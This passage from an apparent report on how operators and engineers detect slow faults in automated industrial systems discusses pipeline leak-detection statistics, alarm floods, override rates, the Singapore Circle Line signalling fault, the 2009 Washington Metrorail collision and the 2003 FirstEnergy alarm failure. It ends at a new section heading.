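A rig often combines automated systems from several suppliers, which can make errors harder to find. Suppose one supplier's program estimates the pressure at the bottom of a well from the flow of drilling fluid, and another supplier's program reads it from a sensor. If the sensor starts to drift, the two figures diverge, but each may look reasonable on its own screen. Mihai asks how the systems could detect and flag such disagreements automatically. This seems one of the more promising ideas in the work, since two estimates with different weaknesses provide independent evidence.

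She also recommends a method called Safe Mode Management for returning control to a person. When something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. This gives the operator time to work out what is wrong. In the formaldehyde simulator, participants needed ten minutes after their first action to deal with the hardest fault, so the extra time could be valuable. But the method depends on the system detecting the problem, and it may miss slow drift.

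Havtil's earlier *Automation and autonomous systems*, a project based on a review of standards and a workshop, also warned that crews may lose situational awareness as their work changes from active control to supervision. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) looked at two real cases of drilling automation and stressed that designers need to understand the work operators actually do.

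### A night shift at the pumping station

Several competent operators can miss a slow trend. In a hypothetical example, wear raises the speed of the pump at the town's pumping station from 80 to 97 per cent over a year. If the rise is even, the speed increases by about 0.02 percentage points in a 12-hour shift. On a screen that shows whole percentages, the reading for a given level of demand changes about once every three weeks.

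When the day operator hands over at six in the evening, he goes through the equipment that is out of service, the alarms that technicians have switched off and the unfinished jobs. Federal regulations published in the eCFR require American pipeline companies to have a written procedure for handovers, including what information the two operators exchange. The pump is running at 88 per cent, as it was at the same time yesterday, so he does not mention it. A handover mostly covers what has changed since the last one, and almost nothing has changed in that time.

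The night operator then starts her routine scan. Pressure is at 5.0 bar and the tank is filling. By midnight the town is asleep and the pump has slowed, but she worked days last month and has no recent night-time speed to compare it with. Shift rotation makes this problem worse than it needs to be. One company the NTSB visited moved its operators between days and nights every month, and another did so after every four shifts.

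The low-water alarm for the tank sounds at three in the morning, as it does most nights. The operator acknowledges it, which silences the alarm and records that somebody responded, but not whether she checked the tank or pressed the button out of habit. Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, criticised industrial alarm systems for concentrating on detecting single events and neglecting what an alarm means for the operator's task. Here, the screen shows the operator that the level is low but does not connect this with the previous forty nights.

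Telephone calls, conversations, paperwork and nuisance alarms can distract operators and make them miss alarms, according to HSE (2001), a method from Britain's workplace safety regulator for judging whether a control room has enough staff. It is even easier for operators to leave a scan of their displays unfinished, because no alarm sounds when they do.

Shortly before five, demand picks up and the operator starts a second pump. Inspectors for the South Dakota PUC, a state regulator, ask pipeline companies whether operators have to stay at the console until the equipment carries out a command like this. While she waits for the second pump, she notices that the first one seems to be working hard, and writes "pump 1 fast?" in the log.

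The note is useful only if somebody can act on it. The next operator reads it, looks at the pump, sees the same speed he saw last week and moves on. A month later, the note is many pages back. A better note would be "88 per cent, was 84 three months ago at the same flow", but she would have had to look up the old figure to write that.

She could also call her supervisor. The South Dakota inspectors' questions about when operators call a supervisor mention overpressure, ruptures, unusual alarms and nuisance alarms, but a pump that has become slightly faster is none of these. The NTSB found that even evidence of a leak is often ambiguous enough that operators ask others to help them decide. Her supervisor would probably first ask how long the pump had been running faster, and she couldn't answer that without a trend.

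The private aids that Mumaw and colleagues admired work best for the person who made them. If an operator has set a temporary alarm at 90 per cent to keep an eye on a pump, she has to mention it when she hands over at six in the morning. Otherwise, when it goes off about six weeks later, the operator on shift may take it for a mistake and remove it.

### What engineers find in the logs

An engineer who plots a year of pump speeds immediately sees the rise caused by wear. The wear is hard to detect in any single reading, and operators don't compare readings from months apart during a shift.

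Some reviews follow a fixed schedule. Nuclear plant operators take weekly samples of the fluid in the turbine control system and look for a rise in acids, a sign that the fluid is breaking down. In *Separating the Noise from the Data in Nuclear Power Plants*, Pandey and Li describe how hard it is to tell such a trend from short-term fluctuations. Weekly sampling also makes detection slow. The cumulative sum chart that needed 38 readings to find a shift of half a standard deviation would take about nine months here.

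Other reviews check the instruments. A technician may take a sensor "off scan", so that SCADA stops collecting its readings, and then forget to restore it. American pipeline companies have to review off-scan sensors every month (Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2011). An operator could still go without a live reading for several weeks between reviews.

Engineers can also look for sensors that still work but give wrong readings. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes methods that use data the plant already collects, such as following trends, averaging readings from duplicate sensors and comparing readings with a baseline. Nuclear Engineering International reports a test of one program, PEANO, on three months of data from 55 signals at an American plant. The program calculated what each instrument should read and plotted the difference from its actual reading. After staff recalibrated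 a steam-flow sensor, the difference was well within the expected limits. With a log of dozens of related signals, engineers can find the kind of sensor fault that stayed hidden in the pumping station's log.

However, engineers lack the operators' knowledge of what happened on shift. A pump's speed may jump because a crew closed a valve for two days, and an engineer can't see that in the graph unless somebody wrote it down. Field operators who walk around the plant may also see a leaking seal or hear a rough bearing that no sensor measures. *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators' Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025) concerns these daily rounds, on which operators look for deviations in readings and in the state of the plant.

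Review is also becoming more continuous. The World Association of Nuclear Operators now uses AI tools to help it monitor plants' performance and predict trends, according to *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026). The association's own chief executive made the claim that this works better.

### What observers and interviews miss

The fieldwork at the two Canadian plants came to about seven and a half hours per operator, less than one 12-hour shift. If a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours, observers who watch for 200 hours have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. They can learn how operators monitor a healthy plant, but rarely whether this monitoring catches faults, and they leave long before a slow drift becomes visible. Operators may also scan more carefully when a researcher is watching them.

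Asking operators how they review automated systems is not enough, because they cannot always explain what they do. Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that watched nuclear operators handle simulated faults in the year after the Three Mile Island accident. One operator would go over to the reactor displays at the right moment, and the observers could not tell what had prompted him. When the observers asked, the operators gave only vague answers.

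Operators sometimes have reason to keep what they know to themselves. Carvalho (2006) cites field studies in which skilled staff regularly departed from official procedures to meet the demands of the job. Whether an outsider might call this a violation or a clever adaptation, an operator is unlikely to describe it to an inspector or in a survey that the employer will read.

Larger samples do not overcome the limits of self-reports. More than 200 pipeline operators and supervisors contributed interviews, survey answers and likelihood ratings to a guide on control-room risks from PHMSA (2008), the federal pipeline regulator. They could report annoying alarms and confusing displays, but not drift that none of them had noticed. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2019) describes assessments in which more than 750 operators rated their own alertness every hour. Tired people may misjudge how tired they are,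 and being asked every hour may have made some operators more alert.

Operators' opinions of AI advice need the same caution, because trust ratings in the formaldehyde simulator did not always match what participants did. To find out whether working operators check the advice, a researcher would have to compare it with their actions in the event log, including some cases where the advice was wrong.

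## What operating records show about detection

Records from routine operation cover far more hours than any observer can, and some show who noticed a fault first. American pipeline companies have to report releases of oil or gas to PHMSA, the federal regulator, including how they learned of each one. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) analysed the 1,337 releases that companies reported between 1 January 2010 and 7 July 2012.

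### Who noticed the leaks first

For pipelines carrying oil, fuels and other hazardous liquids, and for long-distance gas lines (gas transmission), they focused on releases along the route, outside the company's own sites. Staff can inspect a pump station on foot, but hundreds of miles of buried pipe depend more on remote detection. For the local networks that deliver gas to homes (gas distribution), they counted every reported release.

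| First to identify the release | Hazardous liquids (197) | Gas transmission (141) | Gas distribution (276) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 33 (17%) | 22 (16%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Company staff and contractors in the field | 52 (26%) | 52 (37%) | 54 (20%) |
| Public or emergency services | 59 (30%) | 42 (30%) | 176 (64%) |
| Whoever caused the damage | 11 (6%) | 15 (11%) | 32 (12%) |
| Other | 10 (5%) | 10 (7%) | 13 (5%) |
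| No answer on the form | 32 (16%) | 0 | 0 |

The control-room row includes releases that operators spotted themselves and those that SCADA or leak-detection software flagged. The leak-detection software, known as computational pipeline monitoring, looks for flows and pressures that are inconsistent with an intact pipe. For liquids, the public and the emergency services detected releases first nearly twice as often as the control room did.

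More than 90 per cent of local gas companies have no SCADA or control room, according to a trade association's comment in PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses*. Those companies rely largely on neighbours smelling gas to detect leaks, so the figure for gas distribution is not evidence of inattentive operators.

Whether the equipment helped detect a leak at all is a fairer test than whether the control room noticed it first, because someone at the site may know at once. An excavator driver who punctures a pipe usually does, and 27 of the 197 liquid releases were mechanical punctures. SCADA was working during 152 of the liquid releases and assisted in detecting 43 of them, or 28 per cent. Leak-detection software was working during 86 and assisted in detecting 17, or 20 per cent. The study's summary lists the two systems as the "leak identifier"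 in these cases, but its detailed tables record only that they assisted.

### Large releases

The oil industry objected that these averages hide the cases that matter most. API/AOPL's *PHMSA Contracted Leak Detection Study* (2012), two American trade associations' comments on the draft, points out that SCADA and leak-detection software identified 12 per cent of all liquid releases but 39 per cent of the larger-than-average ones. The counts in the final report match these percentages, at 23 of all 197 releases and 11 of the 28 larger ones. Operators spotted two more of the larger releases themselves, which brings the control room's share of those to 13 of 28, or 46 per cent.

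The 132 releases from the wall or seam of a pipe had a median volume of 1,004 gallons and an average of 29,230. Twenty-eight large releases, each above that average, made up about 90 per cent of the volume from this type. The control room was first to detect 46 per cent of these large releases, compared with 20, or 12 per cent, of the other 169 liquid releases along the route. A regulator who wants to keep oil out of rivers should care more about the 46 per cent than about the control room's overall rate of 17 per cent.

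The higher figure is still not very comforting. SCADA was working during all 28 large releases, yet people outside the control room were the first to notice more than half of them, including eight first noticed by the public or the emergency services. The figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 28 releases. If these were a random sample, the true share first noticed by the control room could be anywhere between about 30 and 65 per cent.

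Sorting releases by size also groups fast releases with slow ones. A pipe can lose 50,000 gallons in minutes because it has ruptured, or over several weeks because nobody has noticed a small leak. Of the 28 large releases, the companies classed six as ruptures, seven as leaks, ten as mechanical punctures and five as something else. SCADA has a good chance of showing a rupture, whereas a slow leak may have become large because the control room missed it. The 46 per cent therefore combines easy detections with hard ones, and would probably be lower for slow leaks alone.

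API/AOPL also complained that companies reporting very small spills do not have to answer the question about who noticed first, which makes the response rate look poor. According to the study's response, this had a negligible effect on the summary. That is nearly right, since leaving out the 32 blank answers raises the control room's share of liquid releases from 17 to 20 per cent.

The associations made a stronger point when they criticised the study for not finding out why the software was so often not the first to detect a leak. Shaw and colleagues do offer a partial explanation. Companies prefer methods that use the meters they already have, and simple monitoring of pressure and flow will catch large ruptures at best. They also suspect that in several of the larger releases, company procedures allowed operators to ignore alarms, restart pumps or open a valve, which made the spill worse.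 API/AOPL added another possible cause, that checking whether an alarm is real can take too long. In these cases the equipment detected the leak and the delay came afterwards, so better detection would have changed little.

### Newer pipeline records

Most releases are still leaks, which control-room operators find hardest to detect. Oil & Gas Journal's *PHMSA needs to develop 2019 Final Rule performance measures* reports that Congress's audit office found that about 79 per cent of hazardous-liquid accidents from 2011 to 2020 were leaks and only 2 per cent were ruptures. In the 2012 study, which counted releases at company sites as well as along the pipeline route, the shares were 74 and 3 per cent. The mix does not seem to have changed much, although the two periods overlap by a year and a half.

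According to IRE's *Leak detection systems not providing as much protection as the public has*, the reporter Lisa Song found in a decade of federal data that the public had detected far more oil spills than leak-detection technology had. Her finding is similar to that of Shaw and colleagues, but it gives weaker support than an independent source would, because both analyses use data from the same reporting system.

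In Europe, *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series, with spills since 1971. Excluding thefts, the 60 companies that supplied full data for 2024 had seven spills on about 32,000 km of pipeline, compared with an average of 3.8 a year over the latest five years. At that average, a company would have a spill about once in 16 years, so an operator could spend half a career in the control room without seeing one. Even the rare targets in the laboratory experiments appeared far more often.

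The European count can't be compared directly with the American one because the European survey normally leaves out spills below one cubic metre (264 gallons), while American companies have to report liquid spills of 5 gallons or more. The most common size among the 132 American releases from pipe walls and seams was 84 gallons, which is below the European threshold.

A change in the reporting threshold can also create an apparent trend. The draft of the American study found that the average spill was smaller in 2010 to 2012 than in 1986 to 2004. API/AOPL pointed out that until 2002 companies had to report spills of most liquids only if they reached 50 barrels (2,100 gallons). Adding thousands of small spills lowers the average even if no pipeline becomes safer. The researchers thought that one exceptionally large spill in the earlier period might also explain the difference, but they removed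 the comparison.

### Times that the reports leave out

The companies' reports give the times when the company identified the release, when its staff arrived and when it shut the line down. They do not reliably include the time when the pipe began to leak, which is when detection delay starts, and companies do not have to state when the control room became aware of the release. Without these last two times, an analyst cannot calculate the detection delay or the full action delay.

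Even the intervals that the reports contain can be misleading. For the largest release in the study, 843,444 gallons of crude oil, the recorded time for staff to arrive on site was zero minutes. When a company's own field staff discover a leak, they are already on site when the interval begins, so a zero is correct but does not measure how long the oil had been flowing.

Shaw and colleagues could calculate a nonzero time between identification and shutdown for 68 of the 197 liquid releases. It was under 15 minutes in 32 cases, between 15 and 40 minutes in 27, and more than an hour in eight, with a maximum of 44.5 hours. Another 47 reports gave the same time for both. Most companies that reported these times therefore stopped the line fairly quickly once they knew about the leak.

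How much of a spill had escaped before the company knew about it is largely guesswork. The study's replies to comments suggest at least 75 per cent on average, but this was an assumption for a cost calculation, not a measurement. If it is even roughly right, companies could reduce spills more by shortening the detection delay than by closing valves faster.

Companies and analysts can also disagree about when a response ended. For one gas accident in Ohio, the study used a shutdown time of 9:55, 67 minutes after the start, when the last valve closed around the failed section. The pipeline companies' association argued that the actual shutdown came at 8:59, 11 minutes after the start, when another valve isolated a longer stretch. Researchers faced the same difficulty when they measured takeover times in the formaldehyde simulator.

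In gas transmission, the longest delay may well come after detection. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) examined 24 incidents in populated areas from 2018 to 2022 for which companies had reported when they identified the failure and when they closed the valves. In 21 of them the companies listed only manual valves, which someone has to drive to and turn, and closure took 4 hours and 43 minutes on average. In the two incidents where the valves on both sides were remotely controlled, closure took 17 and 50 minutes.

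The volumes in the same reports are much harder to interpret. Gas companies released about 113 times as much gas in incidents with manual valves as in those with remote ones, but only four incidents involved remote valves. Liquid pipelines, by contrast, released 1.5 to 3 times as much where the valves were remote, probably because companies install remote valves on bigger pipelines, which have more to spill.

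### Alarm counts

An event log also shows how many alarms an operator receives. The daily total can hide an alarm flood, a burst in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can read and answer them. Suppose a control room logs 144 alarms in a day, an average of one every ten minutes. If 120 of them arrive in the half-hour after a power failure, the operator has 15 seconds for each, and only 24 arrive during the rest of the day. The operator is likely to miss a real fault that starts during that half-hour.

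In the Gramercy pipeline accident, the operator misread the second of three alarms that arrived within 15 seconds. A daily average would not reveal such bursts, so a supervisor should count alarms over short periods and look at the periods with the most alarms.

A low alarm count is not necessarily a good sign either. The draft of the leak study described leak-detection systems that no longer gave false alarms but gave "virtually no alarms of any kind" and would report only large ruptures at best. API/AOPL denied that this was true of every company's pipelines. They also described the opposite mistake, a system so sensitive that its operators learn to assume each alarm is false. Both mistakes lead to missed leaks, but only the second produces a high alarm rate. An engineer can judge an alarm system only by matching its alarms with confirmed faults, and most control rooms have too few confirmed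 leaks to do this with any precision.

### The faulty train on the Circle Line

Sometimes a problem is obvious but its source is hard to find. In late August 2016, driverless trains on Singapore's Circle Line began to lose their signalling connection and make emergency stops. The cause was still unknown in early November, when data scientists from GovTech, the government's technology agency, examined the log of stoppages, which recorded the date, time and place of each one and the train's number and direction of travel.

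They started with the obvious explanations. Faulty trackside equipment should have stopped trains at one place, but the stoppages occurred all along the line. A fault in one train's receiver should have stopped the same train repeatedly, but many different trains had stopped. Time of day explained little, since stoppages increased when more trains were running.

The team then plotted each stoppage as a dot on a chart of time against place. Many of the dots fell along sloping lines, as if something were moving down the track at about the speed of a train and stopping one train after another. The stopped trains were travelling in the opposite direction, which suggested that a train was disrupting the signals of those it passed.

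To test the idea, the data scientists linked stoppages that were close enough in time and place for one moving train to have caused them. Such a train could explain roughly three-quarters of the stoppages. They could not identify it from the log, which listed the trains that had stopped, because the train causing the interference could keep running normally. Video of trains at the stations suggested which train it was, and when engineers ran that train in a trial, the interference returned.

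The trial was important because people who make enough plots of the same data will eventually find a pattern that is due to chance. The log also had an advantage over the pipeline reports in that it probably contained nearly every instance of the problem, since an emergency stop is hard to miss. Interpreting the data took more than two months, which counts towards the action delay. The log contained all the necessary fields throughout that time, but looking at them one by one did not reveal the moving train.

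### Overrides

Override records might seem a more direct measure of oversight, because each one shows an operator rejecting what the automation does or recommends. The National Energy System Operator, which runs the control room for Britain's electricity grid, publishes a similar measure called the skip rate. Companies that run power stations and batteries submit prices for raising or lowering their output, and control room engineers choose among these offers to balance supply and demand. A skip occurs when an engineer passes over a cheaper unit and uses a more expensive one.

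Battery owners have complained that engineers skip them too often, but a skip can be the right decision. The cheaper unit may be on the wrong side of a congested power line, or a battery may not hold enough charge to run for as long as the grid needs it. Other skips are for convenience, since a busy engineer can send one instruction to a large power station more easily than ten to small batteries. The skip rate alone does not distinguish between these reasons. A list of units in order of price is also not quite a recommendation, because it leaves out much of what the engineer has to consider.

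The same problem arises when a program does make recommendations. Suppose it makes 100, of which 90 are right. Operator A overrides the ten wrong ones, and operator B overrides ten of the right ones. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but A ends up with 100 right decisions and B with 80.

Changes in the override rate are ambiguous too. If overrides fall from ten a week to one, the program may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking it. A company that is pleased with its new system will be inclined to believe the first explanation. To tell which is true, a reviewer has to examine a sample of decisions, including recommendations that operators accepted, and judge which were right given what the operators knew at the time. This is difficult for overrides, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. It would help if operators recorded a specific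 reason for each override when they made it, rather than a phrase such as "operational reasons".

### Deviations that nobody found

All the pipeline percentages are based only on leaks that someone eventually found. The control room was first to notice 33 of 197 reported liquid releases, or 17 per cent. If another 100 leaks along those routes were still undiscovered in July 2012, its share of all leaks would be 33 of 297, or 11 per cent. Nobody knows how many leaks were undiscovered, and the control room's share of all leaks is 17 per cent only if there were none.

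Some undiscovered leaks could be large. Leak-detection software depends on flow meters, and according to the draft of the leak study, it was difficult to find meters with a reliable accuracy much better than 1 per cent. API/AOPL replied that most meters used for billing are accurate to within 0.25 per cent. On a pipeline that carries 100,000 barrels (4.2 million gallons) a day, a 1 per cent error is 42,000 gallons a day and a 0.25 per cent error is 10,500. Even with the better meters, a leak of 10,500 gallons a day could exceed the study's average release within three days and still look like ordinary metering error. Averaging over a longer period removes random errors but not constant ones.

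People would probably see or smell many leaks of that size, at least in populated areas. In one case that Cech and colleagues mention, a slow leak from a crude oil line in a remote area was already on fire when someone discovered it.

Audits of industrial control loops can partly avoid the problem of counting only known failures. An engineer can calculate a measure such as the Harris index from the logged readings of every loop in a plant, including loops that no operator has complained about. The audit can therefore reveal poor control that people have come to accept.

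At a hypothetical plant with 400 control loops, operators have reported faults in ten. An audit finds 50 faulty loops, which technicians confirm. The operators had reported eight of these, so they had missed 42, and the audit had missed the other two faults that they reported.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many faults nobody found. The audit caught eight of the ten faults that the operators knew about, or 80 per cent. If the 50 faults it found were 80 per cent of all faults, the total is 50/0.8, or about 62. The operators and the audit together found 52, which leaves about ten undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

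The estimate assumes that the audit is no more likely to miss a fault the operators missed than one they noticed. That is doubtful for drift, because both the operators and the audit would miss a fault such as a constant sensor error. The true number of undiscovered faults would then be higher than ten.

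## Accidents in which recorded irregularities went unnoticed

Accident investigators sometimes find a fault that operators and auditors both missed. They work from the same records, but they know which place and hour to examine, so a pattern that is obvious in their report may have been hard to see in the control room. Three accidents, on a metro, on a power grid and at a fuel depot, illustrate different reasons a serious fault may not stand out.

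On 22 June 2009, a train on Washington's Metrorail ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. Automatic train control should have kept the trains apart, but it had stopped detecting the one in front. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the system had failed to detect almost every train on that stretch of track for five days.

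### How the track lost its trains

Metrorail's lines have about 3,000 track circuits, each covering one section of track. A transmitter at one end sends an audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, a relay indicates that the section is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and indicates that the section is occupied. A broken wire also stops the signal, so the circuit fails safely by indicating that the section is occupied.

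A circuit that reports a train where there is none only delays traffic, but one that reports vacant with a train on it is dangerous, because the next train may receive a command to enter the section. Metrorail staff called a circuit "bobbing" when it kept switching between vacant and occupied with no train present.

Circuit B2-304, at the site of the collision, began bobbing on 12 December 2007, about five hours after technicians replaced the device that connects the receiver to the rails. Metrorail opened a work order in February 2008 and closed it that September without recording what anyone had done, but the bobbing continued.

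On 17 June 2009 a crew replaced the matching device at the transmitter end. To get the circuit working with the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, well within the permitted range. The transmitter's amplifier also produced stray pulses, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. At the higher power, these pulses were strong enough and similar enough to the real signal to keep the relay indicating "vacant".

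For five days, trains still made it through B2-304. Metrorail's system sends speed commands only to sections that detect a train, so a train on B2-304 received none, and the speed display in its cab fell to zero. The train slowed but coasted into the next section, which detected it, and then continued normally. On 22 June, the driver of train 214 was operating it manually and had slowed for a train ahead, so it entered B2-304 at about 25 mph, although its last command allowed 45. It stopped entirely inside the faulty section, and the system, which did not detect it, sent train 112 behind it a command to go at 55 mph. The driver of train 112 braked, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision.

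### What reached the control room

A program in the control room compared reports from neighbouring sections and raised an alarm when one did not fit. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for sections that seemed falsely occupied and about 3,000 for sections that seemed falsely vacant, or about one alarm every 75 seconds. Because bobbing circuits caused so many, Metrorail classed these alarms as minor. If no operator acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the program acknowledged and deleted it. A coloured symbol stayed on the track diagram only until the section's reports looked normal again.

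The alarms about B2-304 were therefore correct, and they appeared on the screen. The NTSB does not blame the operators for missing them. It was unclear how Metrorail expected operators to respond to such an alarm, and anyone receiving thousands of alarms a week would have become less responsive to them.

A count of alarms by circuit might have worked better. About 100 circuits produced most of the alarms, and even if they had produced all 3,000 of the weekly "vacant" alarms, they would have averaged only 30 a week each. A busy metro line surely carries more than 30 trains a day, so B2-304 probably passed the weekly total of a typical bad circuit within a day of the repair. The control-room software could produce such reports, but the operators' screens showed the alarms one at a time.

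The same software also deleted trains from the display without an alarm. Bobbing circuits created more than 1,000 false trains a week, and to clear them the program removed any train whose sections had all reported vacant for 30 seconds. Train 214 disappeared from the screen at 4:57:39, about half a minute before the collision.

Drivers had evidence of the fault too. Nearly all who crossed B2-304 in the five days briefly lost their speed commands, but investigators found no record that any of them reported it. Such losses were common when trains ran close together, and the driver of train 214 thought the train ahead had caused his. The NTSB cites the 1993 complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh to explain why the driver of train 112 would have trusted her speed command.

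### Work order 7169867

The crew that fitted the new part noticed the bobbing and reported it. Their leader phoned her supervisor, who told her to stay and watch two trains go through. She also tried a new circuit card, which didn't help. Just before six in the morning, she told the maintenance desk in the control room that she had seen no problem with train detection but that B2-304 and its neighbour, B2-312, were still bobbing. The crew then went off duty, and she expected the desk to pass the job on to the next crew. At 6:50 the desk opened work order 7169867, for B2-304 only.

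The order correctly described a fault in which B2-304 sometimes reported a train that was not there, which Metrorail did not regard as a safety problem. It did not indicate that real trains were going undetected.

Few people were likely to read work order 7169867. Metrorail used incident tickets for unusual events in train operations, and the operations staff in the control room had to open them. A work order could exist without a ticket, and this one had none. Maintenance managers reviewed the open tickets, so the order never appeared on any list they saw. Shift supervisors were supposed to review the open work orders for their areas, but nobody acted on this one before the collision.

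It was one of ten open repair orders on the Red Line. Between 17 and 22 June, maintenance staff completed nine repair orders and 39 orders for preventive work. A Metrorail superintendent told the inquiry that problems affecting train movements took priority, and the installation crew's supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains". Under that rule, a circuit that wrongly shows "occupied" is urgent because it holds up trains, while one that wrongly shows "vacant" can wait because trains keep running.

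Metrorail had planned to replace the transmitter and receiver modules at Fort Totten in the week of 22 June. That August, the same replacement fixed B1-245, a nearby circuit that had also been failing to detect trains.

The definitions of detection delay and action delay fit this case poorly. The control-room program probably raised an alarm about the first trains to go missing, so by those definitions the detection delay was very short and the rest of the five days was action delay. But it seems generous to call the fault detected, because nobody recognised it in that time and a program had deleted each alarm after a minute.

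### Why the technicians' checks seemed to pass

Technicians test a track circuit with a shunt, an electrical bridge with a resistance of 0.06 ohm that they lay across the rails in place of a train's wheels. If the relay drops, the circuit passes. After the collision, investigators tried this in three places on B2-304:

| Position of the shunt | Result |
|---|---|
| Transmitter end | Detected |
| Middle | Not detected, even with a wire of almost no resistance |
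| Receiver end | Detected intermittently |

The five circuits before B2-304 on the line detected the shunt in all three positions. Metrorail's 1982 maintenance instruction specified a single shunt ten feet from the transmitter end, the only one of the three positions where B2-304 reliably passed.

Metrorail's engineers had known about this weakness for four years. In June 2005, a circuit between the Rosslyn and Foggy Bottom stations failed to detect one stopped train and then another. The drivers behind them had to brake, and stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet away. The engineers found that a faulty circuit could detect a shunt at either end but not in the middle, and that month they issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle as well. A second bulletin, in October 2006, required tests with the shunt in three positions after the kind of replacement that the crew later made on B2-304.

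The bulletins did not change what technicians did. The NTSB told Metrorail's general manager in 2010 that none of the five technicians and one supervisor it interviewed knew of the 2005 bulletin, though all six worked there at the time. The supervisor knew of the 2006 bulletin but thought it applied only to a different type of part. The form for recording tests had a box for each end of the circuit but none for the middle.

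On 17 or 18 June (the NTSB's report gives both dates), other technicians carried out the routine quarterly test on B2-304. They used one shunt, at the transmitter end, and the circuit passed. They then saw the circuit bobbing, measured the line voltage and found that it matched earlier readings. The bobbing stopped while they were working. They recorded it in the equipment room logbook but did not call the maintenance desk, and did not know about the open work order. Their voltage check was reasonable but could not reveal the stray pulses. The NTSB concluded that even the manufacturer's own maintenance procedure would not have detected them.

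The leader of the installation crew said that the circuit had detected all three shunts she used. The NTSB doubts that any of them was placed in the middle of the circuit, because the circuit consistently failed there afterwards. The stored data could not be used to check this, because the circuit had been bobbing too often during the test. She also said that the circuit had detected the first train of the morning, but the log shows that it had not. Perhaps there was a short false occupancy as the train passed, since the circuit was still bobbing for a second or two at a time.

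### What the stored records contained

The control-room computer polled the equipment once a second and stored every change, indexed by device. Operators saw many circuits at one moment, while investigators could call up the records of one circuit over many months. Those records clearly showed that circuit B2-304 had been falsely reporting trains since December 2007 and had missed almost every real one from 17 June 2009.

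A train can't skip a section of track, so each circuit's record can be checked against its neighbours. In an invented example, a train passes through three sections at about 45 mph. The times are in seconds after it enters B2-312:

| State of B2-304 | B2-312 occupied | B2-304 occupied | B2-301 occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 to 22 | 15 to 33 | from 26 |
| Failed | 0 to 22 | Never | from 28 |

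With the failed circuit, the system does not detect the train anywhere on the line between seconds 22 and 28. An operator who saw this once could take it for a flicker, but a list of several hundred trains would show the same gap in almost every row.

After the near-collisions at Rosslyn, Metrorail's engineers had written a program that searched the records for lost trains. It looked for sections recorded as vacant less than three seconds after a train entered the next one. A four-car train cannot completely leave a section that quickly, so the section's circuit must have lost it. The engineers ran the program weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and advised running it once a month on three hours of peak traffic. Some managers later claimed that staff had done so, but a superintendent who looked for documentation found none.

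A monthly search would probably not have prevented the collision. B2-304 failed to detect trains for only five days, so a monthly search would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling in that period. A weekly search would have had about a 70 per cent chance, and a daily one would almost certainly have found the fault in time. This kind of search can find a fault only after the system has lost at least one train.

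It would have been better at finding slower cases. Technicians noticed in December 2007 that B1-245 was not detecting trains. Over the next 16 months they adjusted it, replaced parts and verified it several times, but according to the records it kept missing trains until August 2009. At Rosslyn, the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, when its surviving records begin, more than 16 years before the near-collisions.

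### The silent alarms of August 2003

Metrorail's operators had too many alarms to notice the real ones, whereas operators at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, lost their alarms on 14 August 2003 when the program that should have alerted them to trouble on the grid failed. IT World Canada describes it as a key program that gave visual and audible indications of events. A bug in the software, which had about four million lines of code, caused the failure, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004).

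EE Power's *DOE report says blackout was FirstEnergy's fault* summarises the findings of a government task force on how the blackout developed:

1. FirstEnergy's Eastlake power station shut down unexpectedly.
2. Three of the company's high-capacity lines short-circuited against trees that it had failed to trim.
3. The Sammis-Star line went out of service, which closed the high-voltage route from eastern into northern Ohio.
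4. Lines in neighbouring areas could not carry the extra load, and the failure spread across eight American states and into Canada.

FirstEnergy's staff did not know that their line-monitoring software had stopped working. An operator in that position has no reason to distrust a screen that shows no alarms, because it looks the same when the grid is healthy.

How soon silence becomes suspicious depends on how often alarms normally sound. If they arrive at random at an average rate of r an hour, the probability of hearing none for t hours is e^(−rt). In a control room with six alarms an hour, the probability of a silent half hour is 5 per cent and of a silent hour about 1 in 400, so an operator might well wonder whether the alarms have failed. With one alarm an hour, the probability of a silent hour is 37 per cent, so the silence is very weak evidence of a failure. Having few false alarms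 is otherwise desirable, but it means operators take longer to notice that the alarms have failed. Real alarms also come in bursts with long gaps between them, which weakens the evidence further.

A regular test signal would remove the ambiguity. The alarm program could send one every minute, and a separate device could alert the operators when one fails to arrive. The device has to be separate because a program that has stopped can't report its own failure.

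Investigators differed in how much weight they gave to the software failure. The interim findings said that it "may have contributed significantly" to the outage. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American grid-reliability body, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed what people and organisations had decided or failed to do. That is a sensible view of responsibility, because FirstEnergy had to make sure that a failed alarm program would be noticed, but it is less useful for explaining what the operators could have done that day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, its final report said that FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, though operators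 were unlikely to do that without knowing that the grid was in trouble.

### The frozen gauge at Buncefield

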